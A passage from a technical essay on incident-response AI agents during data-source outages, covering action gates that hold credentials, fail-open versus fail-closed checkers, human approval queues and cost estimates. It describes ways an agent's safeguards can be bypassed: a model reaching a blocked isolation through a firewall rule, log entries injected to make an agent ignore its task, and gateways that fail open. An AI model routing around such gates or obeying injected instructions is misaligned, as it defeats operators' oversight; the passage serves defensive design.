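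Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. The figure so measures agreement with analysts, who can see the AI's verdict before they decide. Elastic also added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which could raise the figure by making agreement the easiest choice. The agents read the analysts' past decisions, which would help them predict an analyst's next decision whether or not it was right. Elastic doesn't report the number of cases or compare the results with a control group.

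This was not a test of an outage, so an agent that lost this context would not necessarily drop back to 60%. But when Elastic used the less accurate version, its analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case themselves. An agent with missing data could waste analysts' time in the same way if it wrote long, confident summaries.

Google has better evidence that investigation helps even when the agent takes no action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause reduced mean time to mitigation by 10% in A/B tests, which compared incidents with and without the tool. People still approved and carried out any response. The incidents were service failures rather than attacks, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many Google tested or whether any data sources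 were down.

If a similar gain applied to the payments server and the damage grew steadily with time, the expected cost of waiting would fall from $30,000 to $27,000. That is a modest saving for one case, but the agent does nothing riskier than read data to achieve it.

Google's alert-enrichment system is also a good model for an agent with missing data. It has read-only access, and it gives engineers verifiable facts with links to the sources instead of speculative conclusions.

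### The case against fallback

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues against fallback in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article announced in 2019. He defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result when the usual one fails. Because a fallback rarely runs, its bugs can stay hidden for years. It is also hard to test, since engineers would have to recreate the conditions of a serious failure. He also asks why engineers wouldn't use the fallback all the time if it were good enough.

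His main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The website showed shipping speeds from a cache on each web server, and if the cache failed, the server queried the main database. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The web servers overloaded the database and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped working too. Without the fallback to the database, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

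An incident-response agent could cause a similar problem. Suppose it normally makes 3 log searches per alert but makes 15 when threat intelligence is unavailable. For 200 alerts, that is 3,000 searches instead of 600. The log system could become too slow for the analysts, who need it more than usual because the agent can't finish its cases.

Gabrielson's argument is strong against these extra searches and against a second service used only in emergencies. It is much weaker against continuing to read the usual sources, because the agent then does nothing new and leaves the missing answer blank. AWS also advises customers to design services that can keep working when a dependency fails. Its *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation* suggests reading from copies of a database so that those reads don't rely on the main one.

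Gabrielson's remedies suit the riskier steps. He recommends running both methods continuously and treating both as valid sources, so an agent could query the second threat-intelligence service for a random share of alerts every day. This would use some of that service's quota but reveal faults before an outage. He also recommends sending data in advance. For example, a company could download a list of malicious addresses every hour and have the agent check it for every alert. If the agent also makes the same local searches for every alert, an outage removes one step from the investigation without adding load.

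### What the analyst receives

D3 Security says that when its product can't reach a source, it gives the analyst the evidence collected so far, the name of the failed source, the number of attempts, and the evidence it still needs to finish. D3 gives no measurements, but this is sensible information to include in a hand-off. The analyst also needs to know which actions the agent has taken, which ones the action gate has blocked, and how the missing evidence would affect them.

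For the payments server, the hand-off might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to isolate the payments server |
| Findings | The payroll software made a two-second connection to an address new to the company. A downloaded file on the clerk's workstation contacted the same address. (Each finding links to its log record.) |
| Failed source | Threat intelligence: timeout at 22:04 after three attempts |
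| Substitute | Smaller threat-intelligence service: nothing found, but it misses most malicious addresses |
| What the missing answer would decide | A hit would justify isolating the server; no hit would not |
| Actions taken | Isolated the clerk's workstation |
| Actions blocked | Isolating the payments server |
| What a person could find out | Whether the payments team or the payroll supplier recognises the address |
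| When waiting becomes more costly than isolating | About 05:30, if nothing changes |

The last entry uses the earlier assumption that an attack on the server does $50,000 of damage an hour. At a probability of 0.52, waiting longer than about seven hours and 20 minutes has a higher expected cost than isolating the server.

Ordinary software should fill in the failed sources, the attempts and the actions from its own records, because the model may leave something out. Wang and colleagues found such omissions when they compared reports based on all the logs with reports based on endpoint logs alone. Some actions were supported by evidence in the first set of reports but not in the second, even though the endpoint logs could still prove them. In 27.3% of these cases, the agent had retrieved enough evidence but hadn't cited it properly.

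The hand-off should also be short. When Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to service failures, can't find the cause, it posts its entire investigation history so that an engineer doesn't have to start again. A security analyst may need that history too, but Elastic's analysts ignored long summaries they didn't trust. A one-page record with a link to the full history would keep the hand-off short and still give the analyst the detail.

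## Blocking remediation outside the model

In the accounts-department case, the action gate stopped the agent from isolating the payments server. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "Never isolate a server while threat intelligence is unavailable," would be less reliable. The model would probably follow it most of the time, but the endpoint tool accepts any well-formed command, so a single lapse could cut off the company's payments.

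### Why an instruction is not enough

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an agent whose rules existed only in its instructions. The agent handled simulated airline bookings under a written policy, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbade. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of 250 trials. In 78% of the failures, the final booking data was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

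Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, small programs that read the booking database before each change and rejected any change that broke a rule. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 trials showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. The gates rejected at least one request in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 trials, so they were not redundant even with a stronger model.

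In one task, a customer lied about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. A firmer instruction wouldn't have helped, because the model had the wrong facts. An incident-response agent also has the wrong facts when it receives a timeout as an empty list.

The experiment doesn't rule out that better prompts could prevent other mistakes. Reddy and colleagues did not test a more forceful prompt, and part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent received with each rejection. In the tool-failure experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, though, telling agents never to invent a value had little effect.

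Gates can also block correct actions. All 161 rejections by the airline cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections blocked correct changes. In the two-machine example, a gate that wrongly required threat intelligence before isolating a workstation would cost $11,800 per case, the difference between the cost of waiting and the cost of acting. Engineers should therefore review what the gate refuses as well as what it allows.

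### How the gate decides

The action gate sits between the agent and the tools that change systems. Only the gate holds the credentials for those tools, so the model can request an isolation but can't send the command itself. Google applies a similar rule to agents that work on its production systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say these agents have identities separate from those of the engineers and receive only the permissions they need, when they need them.

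Each request has three fixed fields: the action, the target and the case number. It has no field for evidence, so the model can't mark an address as clean in the request. The gate reads the evidence states the wrapper recorded and applies the rules the designers set for each action.

```
decide(request, now):
    if a field is missing or invalid:             return REFUSE
    if the action is not on the approved list:    return REFUSE

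    role = the target's role in a usable asset record, or "unknown"
    if there are no rules for (action, role):     return ASK

    decision = ALLOW
    for each source in the rules for (action, role):
        record = newest record from that source for this case
        if usable(record, now):
            result = rule for the answer in the record
        else:
            result = rule for missing data
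        decision = the stricter of decision and result
    return decision

usable(record, now):
    the record exists, its state is "fresh answer" or "nothing found",
    and it has not expired
```

The gate applies a "block" rule as ASK, which sends the request to a person. REFUSE rejects a request that nobody could sensibly approve, such as one without a target. A rule can also return LIMIT, which is between ALLOW and ASK in strictness. If the function crashes, the gate should treat the result as ASK.

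The line that checks for missing rules is easy to leave out. Without it, an action with no rules would have no sources to check, so the loop would do nothing and the function would return ALLOW. *Route Before Response* (2026), which describes a similar policy engine for customer-service software, ends its list of rules with one that allows any remaining action in the catalogue. Its model can't override the engine, and the engine asks a clarifying question if a request refers to an object the software can't identify. Those safeguards may be enough for customer service, but a gate for remediation should follow Saltzer and Schroeder and send any action without a rule to a person.

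The table below shows the two isolation requests during the threat-intelligence outage. An "Allow" entry means only that the source gives no reason to stop.

| Check | Clerk's workstation | Payments server |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and action | Valid | Valid |
| Asset record | Fresh: ordinary workstation | Fresh: payments server |
| Endpoint telemetry | Fresh, suspicious connection: allow | Fresh, suspicious connection: allow |
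| Identity data | Not needed | Fresh, no planned work by an administrator: allow |
| Threat intelligence | Timeout: allow | Timeout: ask |
| Decision | ALLOW | ASK |

The agent used the same command for both machines, and the asset record determined which rules applied. If the model could choose between "isolate workstation" and "isolate server", it could apply the workstation's rules to the server by picking the wrong command. If the asset inventory had been down as well, both roles would have been "unknown" and both requests would have gone to a person.

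After the gate refuses an action, the model may try to reach the same goal another way, such as by having the firewall block the payments server's own address, which would also cut off payments. The gate should therefore check an action's effect on the target as well as its name. For example, it could apply the rules for isolating a machine to any request to block a company address.

### Checking again at execution

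Data can expire between the gate's decision and the command. Suppose the threat-intelligence service recovers, and at 22:40 the gate accepts its report that the address is malicious and allows the agent to isolate the server. The identity record dates from 22:26 and expires after 15 minutes, at 22:41. If the endpoint tool is too busy to take the command until 22:43, the decision by then rests on an expired record.

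A condition can change between an agent's check and its action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday agent tasks, such as handling bank payments and calendar entries. In 56 of them, the agent read something and later acted as if it had not changed. Rewriting the users' prompts to discourage this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into one tool worked better. Together with the other defences, it cut the average gap between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

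The gate should likewise rerun the decision function immediately before sending the command, as part of the same operation. At 22:43 it would find that the identity record has expired, so it would query the directory. If the directory confirms that nobody planned work on the server, the gate sends the command. If the directory doesn't respond, it passes the request to a person.

An unexpired record can still be wrong if, for example, somebody moved the payroll software five minutes after the last lookup. Before an action as disruptive as isolating the payments server, the gate should repeat the lookups even if the records have not expired. The few seconds this adds do little harm compared with a mistake.

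Human approval needs a second check too. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* for AegisAgent, an open-source gateway that authorises agents' actions, describes approvals that expire, work only once, and apply only to the exact action the person saw. The software computes a fingerprint of the action at approval and blocks any action with a different fingerprint, so an agent can't get approval to isolate one machine and then isolate another.

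If threat intelligence is still unavailable at the second check, the check will return ASK again, even though an analyst has approved the isolation. The approval should therefore record which sources were missing when the analyst decided. If no other sources are missing at the second check, the gate can send the command. If the asset record has since expired and the gate can't renew it, the analyst has to decide again.

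### Google's control plane

Google's system for responding to service failures separates the agent that investigates from the software that changes production. The agent, AI Operator, can't run a script on a server. It sends a request to a control plane called Actus, which offers a limited list of tools and turns each request into a specific plan. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Actus then checks the plan in several ways:

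- It performs a dry run, which predicts the effects of the action without changing anything.
- It confirms that the action relates to an open incident.
- It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
- It assesses the risk under current conditions. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at a quiet time but dangerous at a regional peak.

The result depends on the agent's level of autonomy. Google defines five levels:

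| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests actions | Decide and act |
| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out the action | Approve each plan |
| L3, high autonomy | Also approves actions in well-defined scenarios | Handle novel situations |
| L4, full autonomy | Manages the whole incident and changes its plan if needed | Nothing required |

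AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. If it requests an L3 action when the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

The split design makes the same kind of change, but in response to missing data. During the threat-intelligence outage, it lowers the payments server to L2 and keeps the clerk's workstation at L3. Google's published triggers do not include missing data, so a company that copied Google's design would have to add that trigger. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't say how often Actus lowered a request or whether doing so prevented any mistakes.

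A dry run could partly make up for a missing asset record. Before isolating an unidentified machine, the gate could list the connections that the isolation would cut. A machine that 40 others were using would probably not be an ordinary workstation. But a payments server might have no connections at ten at night, so an empty list would not show that isolation was safe. A dry run also can't determine whether the attack is real.

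After Actus acts, it keeps checking the systems to see whether the action succeeded. Engineers can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from every agent. A similar control would help a security team when a source fails without producing an error, as Cloudflare's scoring software did when it gave every request a zero. The gate would accept those scores as fresh, but an analyst who noticed the pattern could stop the agent from acting on them.

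### Fixed lists of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a security agent that can't write commands (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). The model chooses an intent from a fixed list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also supplies an argument, such as the address to block. Ordinary code then checks that the intent is on the list and the argument has the right format, inserts the argument into a prepared command, and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.

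A separate proxy screens the model's inputs and outputs, using further model calls to look for hostile instructions, such as a command in a log entry for the agent to ignore its task. The researchers tested it on 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the adversarial inputs, and the proxy raised this to 94.5%, with one false alarm. Median latency rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a request that passes the proxy needs three model calls, each longer than the single short call in the comparison.

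A faster version used a small model to decide which inputs needed the full check. Its median latency was 0.18 seconds, but it caught 58.0% of the adversarial inputs. A fourteen-second delay is acceptable before isolating a machine, since an analyst would take much longer to respond. It could be a problem in a large incident if hundreds of requests had to be checked one after another.

In a live test, the researchers injected 54 alerts from three kinds of simulated attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. The system was in manual mode, so none took effect. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the attacker's address. In one proposal, the model chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected it. In the third attack, which used a stolen account, the model proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

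Koutidis and colleagues count those last four proposals as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. That seems generous, since the attacker would have kept the account. The same checks would also let the agent block the payroll supplier, whose address has the right format too. A fixed list limits what the agent can do, but an action on the list can still be wrong for the case.

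The experiment tests hostile input but not missing data. No data source failed, and none of the checks on the model's intents uses the result of a lookup. The design is still useful during an outage. An attacker could write a log entry that lists an address as an approved supplier's, and if threat intelligence is down, the model has less evidence that the entry is false. A gate that takes suppliers' addresses from the company's own records would not be affected by the entry.

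*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) applies a similar check to the agent's conclusion. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain. The software acts only if the agent's final report has all the fields and names a permitted action. It labels each result, for example "valid block", "no action" or "schema failure", so engineers can see why an agent did not act.

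The researchers ran 18 simulated attacks on a small company network, using two agents and three models. In 13 trials, the agent submitted a valid report and the software blocked the attacker's address 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. In those trials, the attack never spread beyond the first machine. In four others, the agent's final answer lacked the required report, and in one the agent submitted a valid report but decided not to act. In all five of these trials, the attacker reached seven machines and stole four files.

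The four rejected answers show that a strict boundary can have drawbacks. In one, the model produced eight reports during the investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The software ignored the earlier reports because later evidence might have changed the agent's conclusion. That rule is sensible for actions, but applying it shouldn't end the case. An incident-response gate could return an incomplete request to the model once for correction, then send it to a person if it is still incomplete.

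Barbieri and colleagues also propose rejecting any target that doesn't appear in the telemetry the agent read. They applied this check only after the trials, and every blocked address was correct. Like e2e-assure's check on cited events, a live version would catch an invented address but not a missing asset record. A further label, such as "evidence missing", would help engineers separate outages from model mistakes. All 18 trials involved a real attack, so they don't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

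### When the gate itself fails

The gate can crash, lose its network connection or return an invalid reply. If the gate holds the only credentials, it can't send commands after a crash, so remediation fails closed automatically. In many products, the agent's software instead holds the credentials and asks a separate checker before it uses a tool, so someone has to decide what happens when the checker doesn't give a usable answer.

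The defaults vary widely. Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which inspects AI agents' prompts and tool calls. Anthropic documents hooks that let a company run its own check before each tool call by Claude Code, its coding agent. Microsoft describes a preview feature in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that sends each proposed tool call to an outside security service. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin for Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks service that scans agents' messages and tool calls.

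| Product | Checker is unreachable or too slow | Checker returns an error or unusable reply | Can a customer change the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | Allow | Allow | Yes, with a separate setting for each |
| Claude Code hooks (Anthropic) | Allow | Allow | Yes, for most command and web hooks |
| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Allow after one second | Allow | Yes |
| Prisma AIRS plugin (cdot65) | Block | Block | Yes |
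| AegisAgent (AegisAgent) | Block | Block | The guide describes no setting |

Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool every time the gateway restarts would be worse than a brief gap in inspection. This argument is reasonable for a coding agent on a laptop, where a restart is far more likely than a disastrous command and the developer can usually undo a mistake. It is much weaker for an agent that can isolate servers, because one bad command during the gap could do more harm than many hours of agent downtime.

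Cisco treats a malformed reply separately because it probably means the system is misconfigured. Blocking the agent would make the fault impossible to ignore, but Cisco recommends allowing the action by default and logging a warning. It recommends blocking on malformed replies for strict production systems, and blocking in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers. An agent that can change production needs to block in both cases, because otherwise an attacker could remove the check by taking the gateway offline.

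Allowing by default also hides mistakes in the setup. In Claude Code, if a hook's file path is mistyped, the hook never runs and the tool call goes ahead with only a notice. A hook that exits with code 1, the usual failure code on Unix systems, doesn't block the call either, because only code 2 does. Anthropic added a setting, "onFailure", that blocks the action if the hook fails. In DefenseClaw, an operator can set some older settings to "closed", but the scripts that make the check ignore them.

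A short time limit can make a slow check ineffective. Microsoft gives the outside service one second to respond. The proxy that Koutidis and colleagues tested took a median of 14 seconds. A check that slow would always time out, and under the default setting every tool call would go ahead unchecked.

The Prisma AIRS plugin blocks by default when a scan fails. It doesn't let a customer choose to fail closed while also letting the model decide whether to request a scan. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, there would be no failed scan to trigger the block. For the same reason, ordinary code should call an action gate for every remediation request, whether or not the model thinks a check is necessary.

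Blocking everything also has drawbacks. If the plugin can't scan an outgoing message, it replaces the message with an apology, so an incident-response agent might be unable to tell an analyst what it found. When AegisAgent's gateway is unreachable, the agent can't make any tool call that the gateway protects, including reads. Under the split design, the agent should still be able to read permitted data and pass on its findings when the gate is down, so these operations need a path that doesn't depend on the gate.

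AegisAgent comes closer to the split design when its audit log can't keep up. If the queue for security events is full, it still evaluates low-risk reads but denies changes and high-risk actions, because nobody could later reconstruct why the agent had made a change. But a large incident could fill the queue just when the agent needs to act, and an attacker might fill it deliberately. Reserving part of the queue for remediation would reduce that risk.

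A gate that fails closed can also block its own repair. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers, can send proposed changes to an outside checker before applying them. Outshift by Cisco warns that one failed request to the checker can stop Kubernetes' own components from starting, and that the whole group of servers may then fail. Outshift advises exempting those components from the check. Similarly, staff should be able to restart the action gate, or reconnect a machine the agent has isolated, without going through the gate.

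The earlier cost figures make the choice between failing open and failing closed less clear. With 50 workstation cases for every server case, acting on everything cost less than blocking all remediation, which seems to favor a gate that fails open, but that calculation assumes the agent requests only the isolations in the example. The models in Barnes's experiment often took wrong containment actions, so acting without a gate could cost much more.

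A company can avoid most of this trade-off by using two gates, in line with MITRE's advice to subdivide components. One gate handles ordinary workstations, using credentials that the endpoint tool accepts only for those machines. The other handles servers and always fails closed. If the workstation gate's rule check crashes, the gate can still allow isolations, because its credentials don't work on the payments server. For the same mix of cases, the total cost would equal that of the split design with a working gate. The two-gate design depends on an accurate list of workstations, so the company must remove a machine from the list before anyone installs the payroll software on it.

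## Handling blocked actions until the source returns

After the action gate blocks the agent from isolating the payments server, the server stays connected until a person decides or the threat-intelligence service recovers. An attacker may need only minutes to move to other machines. If approval usually takes longer than that, failing closed protects the server from the agent's mistakes but leaves the rest of the network exposed.

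### How fast attackers move

The 29-minute average mentioned earlier is CrowdStrike's (2026) figure for *breakout time*, the period between an attacker's first access and their move to another system, in criminal attacks in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026) points out that the average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the attacker move. It leaves out attackers who never got past the first machine, so it doesn't mean that a typical attack spreads within half an hour.

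Attackers who break in sometimes pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work at once. The 22-second figure does not measure how soon damage follows. Hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

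Attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft "in the fastest cases we investigated", according to the *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) from Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team. Sivesind (2026), in *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, specifies that these were the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the fastest quarter took 285 minutes a year earlier. The incidents date from October 2024 to September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), so attackers may have become faster since.

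Later cases vary widely in speed. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that in July an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in under 13 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes an AI-assisted intrusion into a company's network that took most of a working day. CrowdStrike's president now says there is "no gap left to measure" between entry and spread. That seems exaggerated given the company's own average breakout time for 2025, but CrowdStrike is looking to replace the metric.

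All of these times are measured from when the attacker gets in, but approval can start only after an alert. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure published its response times after an attack in September 2026, which Columbus gives as 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The institute relies on volunteers who had to gather in person, so a staffed SOC should respond much sooner. But a company that also took 19 minutes to detect an attacker would have only ten minutes left before an average breakout.

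Detection can also take so long that approval time hardly matters. Kutscher reports that attackers spend a median of 14 days in a network before anyone notices, a period known as dwell time.

### What the delay costs

The table below compares four assumed approval times for the payments server. The first cost column uses the earlier figures, with a 0.6 probability of an attack that does $50,000 of damage an hour. The second assumes that a real attacker also spreads 29 minutes after the alert and does another $250,000 of damage elsewhere. Isolating the server immediately has an expected cost of $160,000 in both cases.

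| Who approves | Time to a decision | Cost of waiting (dollars) | Cost if the attacker spreads (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst on duty with no queue | 5 minutes | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| An analyst on duty with six requests ahead | 35 minutes | 17,500 | 167,500 |
| An on-call analyst at home | 1 hour | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Nobody until the morning | 10 hours | 300,000 | 450,000 |

If approval takes five minutes, waiting does much less harm than acting, even against an attacker who would spread. If it takes 35 minutes, the spread means waiting does slightly more harm. Attackers are therefore too fast for human approval at a company with a long queue or no night shift, but not at one that can put a prepared case in front of an analyst within minutes. A readiness questionnaire from SANS asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A company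 that answers no should not rely on human approval at night.

No approval process would stop a 27-second breakout, but an agent acting alone would probably be too slow as well. The agent in the accounts-department case takes about 18 seconds to give up on a failed lookup and has two minutes to investigate.

Speed matters most when acting and waiting cost about the same. When the asset inventory was down in the earlier example, isolating the unidentified machine cost $16,180 and waiting cost $13,800. If the attack did 18% more damage during the wait, isolation would be cheaper.

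### Smaller actions

SOC staff disagree about whether a delay or a wrong action is worse. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners about language models in their work. One analyst thought automated actions too risky. Another considered delay the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That reasoning applies to a clerk's account, but not to the account that runs the payroll software.

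While a request waits, the agent may be able to take a smaller action that doesn't depend on the missing data. A PCQuest article based on an interview with Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos gives the examples of stopping a suspicious process from moving across systems and stopping a user from opening more sessions. Analysts keep investigating in the meantime. According to the article, such restrictions may interrupt legitimate work.

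The agent could block the payments server from opening administrator connections to other machines while payments continue. Suppose a mistaken restriction costs $5,000 because staff have to postpone an update, and a correct one prevents $20,000 of damage. The restriction is then worth applying if the probability of an attack is above 0.2. Even a clean result from threat intelligence would leave that probability at 0.38, so the agent can apply the restriction during the outage without waiting for that source.

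A small restriction may not delay an attacker for long. Columbus describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the domain controller. The request to isolate the server should therefore stay in the queue after the response agent applies the smaller restriction.

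### Authority granted in advance

Ransomware that is already encrypting files may do too much damage in five minutes for an agent to wait for approval. Sivesind argues that security teams must let AI agents carry out "surgical containment actions" without waiting for a person. e2e-assure admits that its approval rules make its most important defences run partly at human speed, and defends this as a deliberate trade-off.

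A company can grant an agent authority in advance for a narrowly defined emergency and still require approval the rest of the time. The main advantage is that someone works out before an attack when the action is justified. Suppose the endpoint tool detects a program encrypting files on the payments server, and an hour's delay would cost $1 million. The probability of an attack needed to justify isolating the server falls from 0.89 to 0.29. Even if the probability were still 0.6, a clean threat-intelligence result would lower it only to 0.38, which is above the new threshold. Isolation would be justified whatever the missing source returned, so this emergency rule is consistent with the split design.

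The emergency rule needs a reliable trigger. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because they were large encrypted transfers. A rule triggered by those alerts could cut off a healthy server every night. A better trigger is a change to decoy files, which no legitimate program has a reason to modify. The action gate can check for such changes without using the model.

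The authority should also run out. For example, the company might let the agent isolate up to ten listed machines within an hour, then require a person to approve any more. Domain controllers would stay off the list. The agent should page the on-call analyst as soon as it uses the rule, since the analyst may need to reverse a mistake or deal with machines the rule doesn't cover.

Protecting backups may be the least disruptive emergency measure. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups delete backups from cloud storage so that their victims can't recover. Suspending deletions for a few hours uses extra storage but otherwise disrupts little, so an agent could do it on weak evidence, even with several sources missing.

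### Forty requests an hour

Suppose an outage blocks 40 actions an hour and a careful review takes five minutes. The reviews take 200 minutes of work every hour, more than three analysts can do even with no other duties. The table shows what happens to a request that arrives three hours into the outage. The waits for four and five analysts assume that requests arrive at random and that reviews vary in length.

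| Analysts reviewing | Reviews an hour | Backlog after three hours | Wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 requests | 2 hours |
| 3 | 36 | 12 requests | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 48 | No steady growth | About 5 minutes |
| 5 | 60 | No steady growth | About 1 minute |

The fifth analyst cuts the average wait by about four minutes, even though four look like enough on a simple count of hours. Real waits could be longer, because an attack tends to produce requests in bursts.

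Grouping requests can help more than adding staff. If 30 of the 40 requests concern the same unfamiliar address, one call to the payroll supplier may settle them all. If that call takes ten minutes and each of the other ten requests takes five, the work falls from 200 minutes to 60, and two analysts could easily keep up. The group approval should still list every machine it covers, so that the gate can reject a target the analyst never saw.

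Analysts should first handle the requests where waiting has the highest expected cost. If the earlier figures describe one hour's damage, leaving the payments server connected has an expected cost of $30,000 an hour, compared with $12,000 for a workstation. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority, because a second group may already have access. If analysts gave every such alert priority, the request to isolate the server could end up behind dozens of requests for workstations. The split design avoids much of this problem by letting the agent isolate ordinary workstations itself.

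### Approval without review

An overloaded analyst can clear the queue by approving everything. The company would then isolate the same machines as it would without a gate, only later. For the payments server, with a five-minute delay, this would cost $162,500: $160,000 for needless isolations and $2,500 for the wait.

In the interview study, practitioners from 17 organisations rated five risks of language models, and in almost every interview they rated over-reliance highest. They blamed causes including time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how, when a model works well, people skip one review and then more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

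Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often anyone approved a wrong action. Most participants came from Western Europe, and the interviews focused on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Still, an outage would probably worsen over-reliance, because it increases analysts' workload and removes facts they could use to spot a mistake.

Rushing saves little by comparison. Cutting each review from five minutes to two lowers the cost of delay for the payments server by $1,500. If the rush leads analysts to approve one request in ten without thinking, the expected cost of needless isolations is $16,000. A shorter queue would offset some of that cost only if the requests behind this one were very urgent.

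Who reviews the case also matters. e2e-assure calls approval by an inexperienced analyst "a rubber stamp with a pulse" and reserves the job for experienced staff. The company sells the services of experienced analysts, so it has an interest in the argument, but participants in Thurner and colleagues' study also said that less experienced analysts tend to trust automated suggestions more.

More explanation from the model may not help. One engineer in the study observed that language models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, which could make an analyst more likely to accept a mistake. The approval form could instead ask for the information that the outage made unavailable. To isolate the payments server, the analyst would enter who on the payments team had checked the address and what they said. An analyst who couldn't reach anyone would have to record that before deciding.

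Most of the practitioners wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That is reasonable for alerts, but an agent that requests isolation whenever it is unsure will fill the queue with poorly supported requests, and reviewers will be more likely to rush their approvals.

### Outages that an attacker causes

An attacker may disable a source on purpose, which gains them time if remediation fails closed and waits for somebody to approve containment, or removes a check on any action that fails open. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups target identity services, which agents also use for enrichment, so an attack on these services can both do damage and deprive the agent of data.

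Local records are vulnerable too. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) reports that organisations' controls blocked 1% of simulated attempts to interfere with command logging. Picus Security sells such simulations, and the result covers one technique rather than outages in general, but it supports the company's advice to check regularly that log sources still work.

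Web browsers have faced the same choice. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if somebody steals the site's private key. Browsers commonly asked the issuer's server whether a certificate was still valid and accepted it if they got no answer, a policy called *soft fail*. This caught revoked certificates on ordinary connections. But an attacker who impersonates a website with a stolen key usually controls part of the victim's connection, and can block the query to the issuer so that the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

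Under the opposite policy, *hard fail*, the browser rejects the certificate if the issuer doesn't respond. An outage at one issuer could then make all of its customers' websites unreachable, which would give attackers a new reason to target issuers. Browser makers have come to rely less on live queries. For example, they send browsers lists of revoked certificates in advance, so an attacker can't hide a listed revocation by blocking the query.

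An agent that closes alerts when threat intelligence is down has the same flaw as soft fail, because an attacker who disables the service gets their alert closed. The hourly list of malicious addresses described earlier would make attacking the service less useful, but it would miss an address the attacker rented that day.

When the agent fails closed, an attacker who disables threat intelligence gains only the time it takes to get approval. That might keep the payments server connected for an extra five minutes on a well-staffed night, or until morning if nobody is on duty. An outage that coincides with a serious alert should therefore page a person immediately.

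### When an outage is evidence of an attack

The agent should normally leave its estimate of an attack unchanged when a lookup fails, and an example shows why. Suppose threat intelligence is unavailable 1% of the time normally and 5% of the time during attacks. An outage is then five times as likely if the attack is real. The payments server's 0.6 probability corresponds to odds of 1.5, since 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by five gives odds of 7.5, and converting those back gives:

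p = 7.5 / (1 + 7.5) = 0.88

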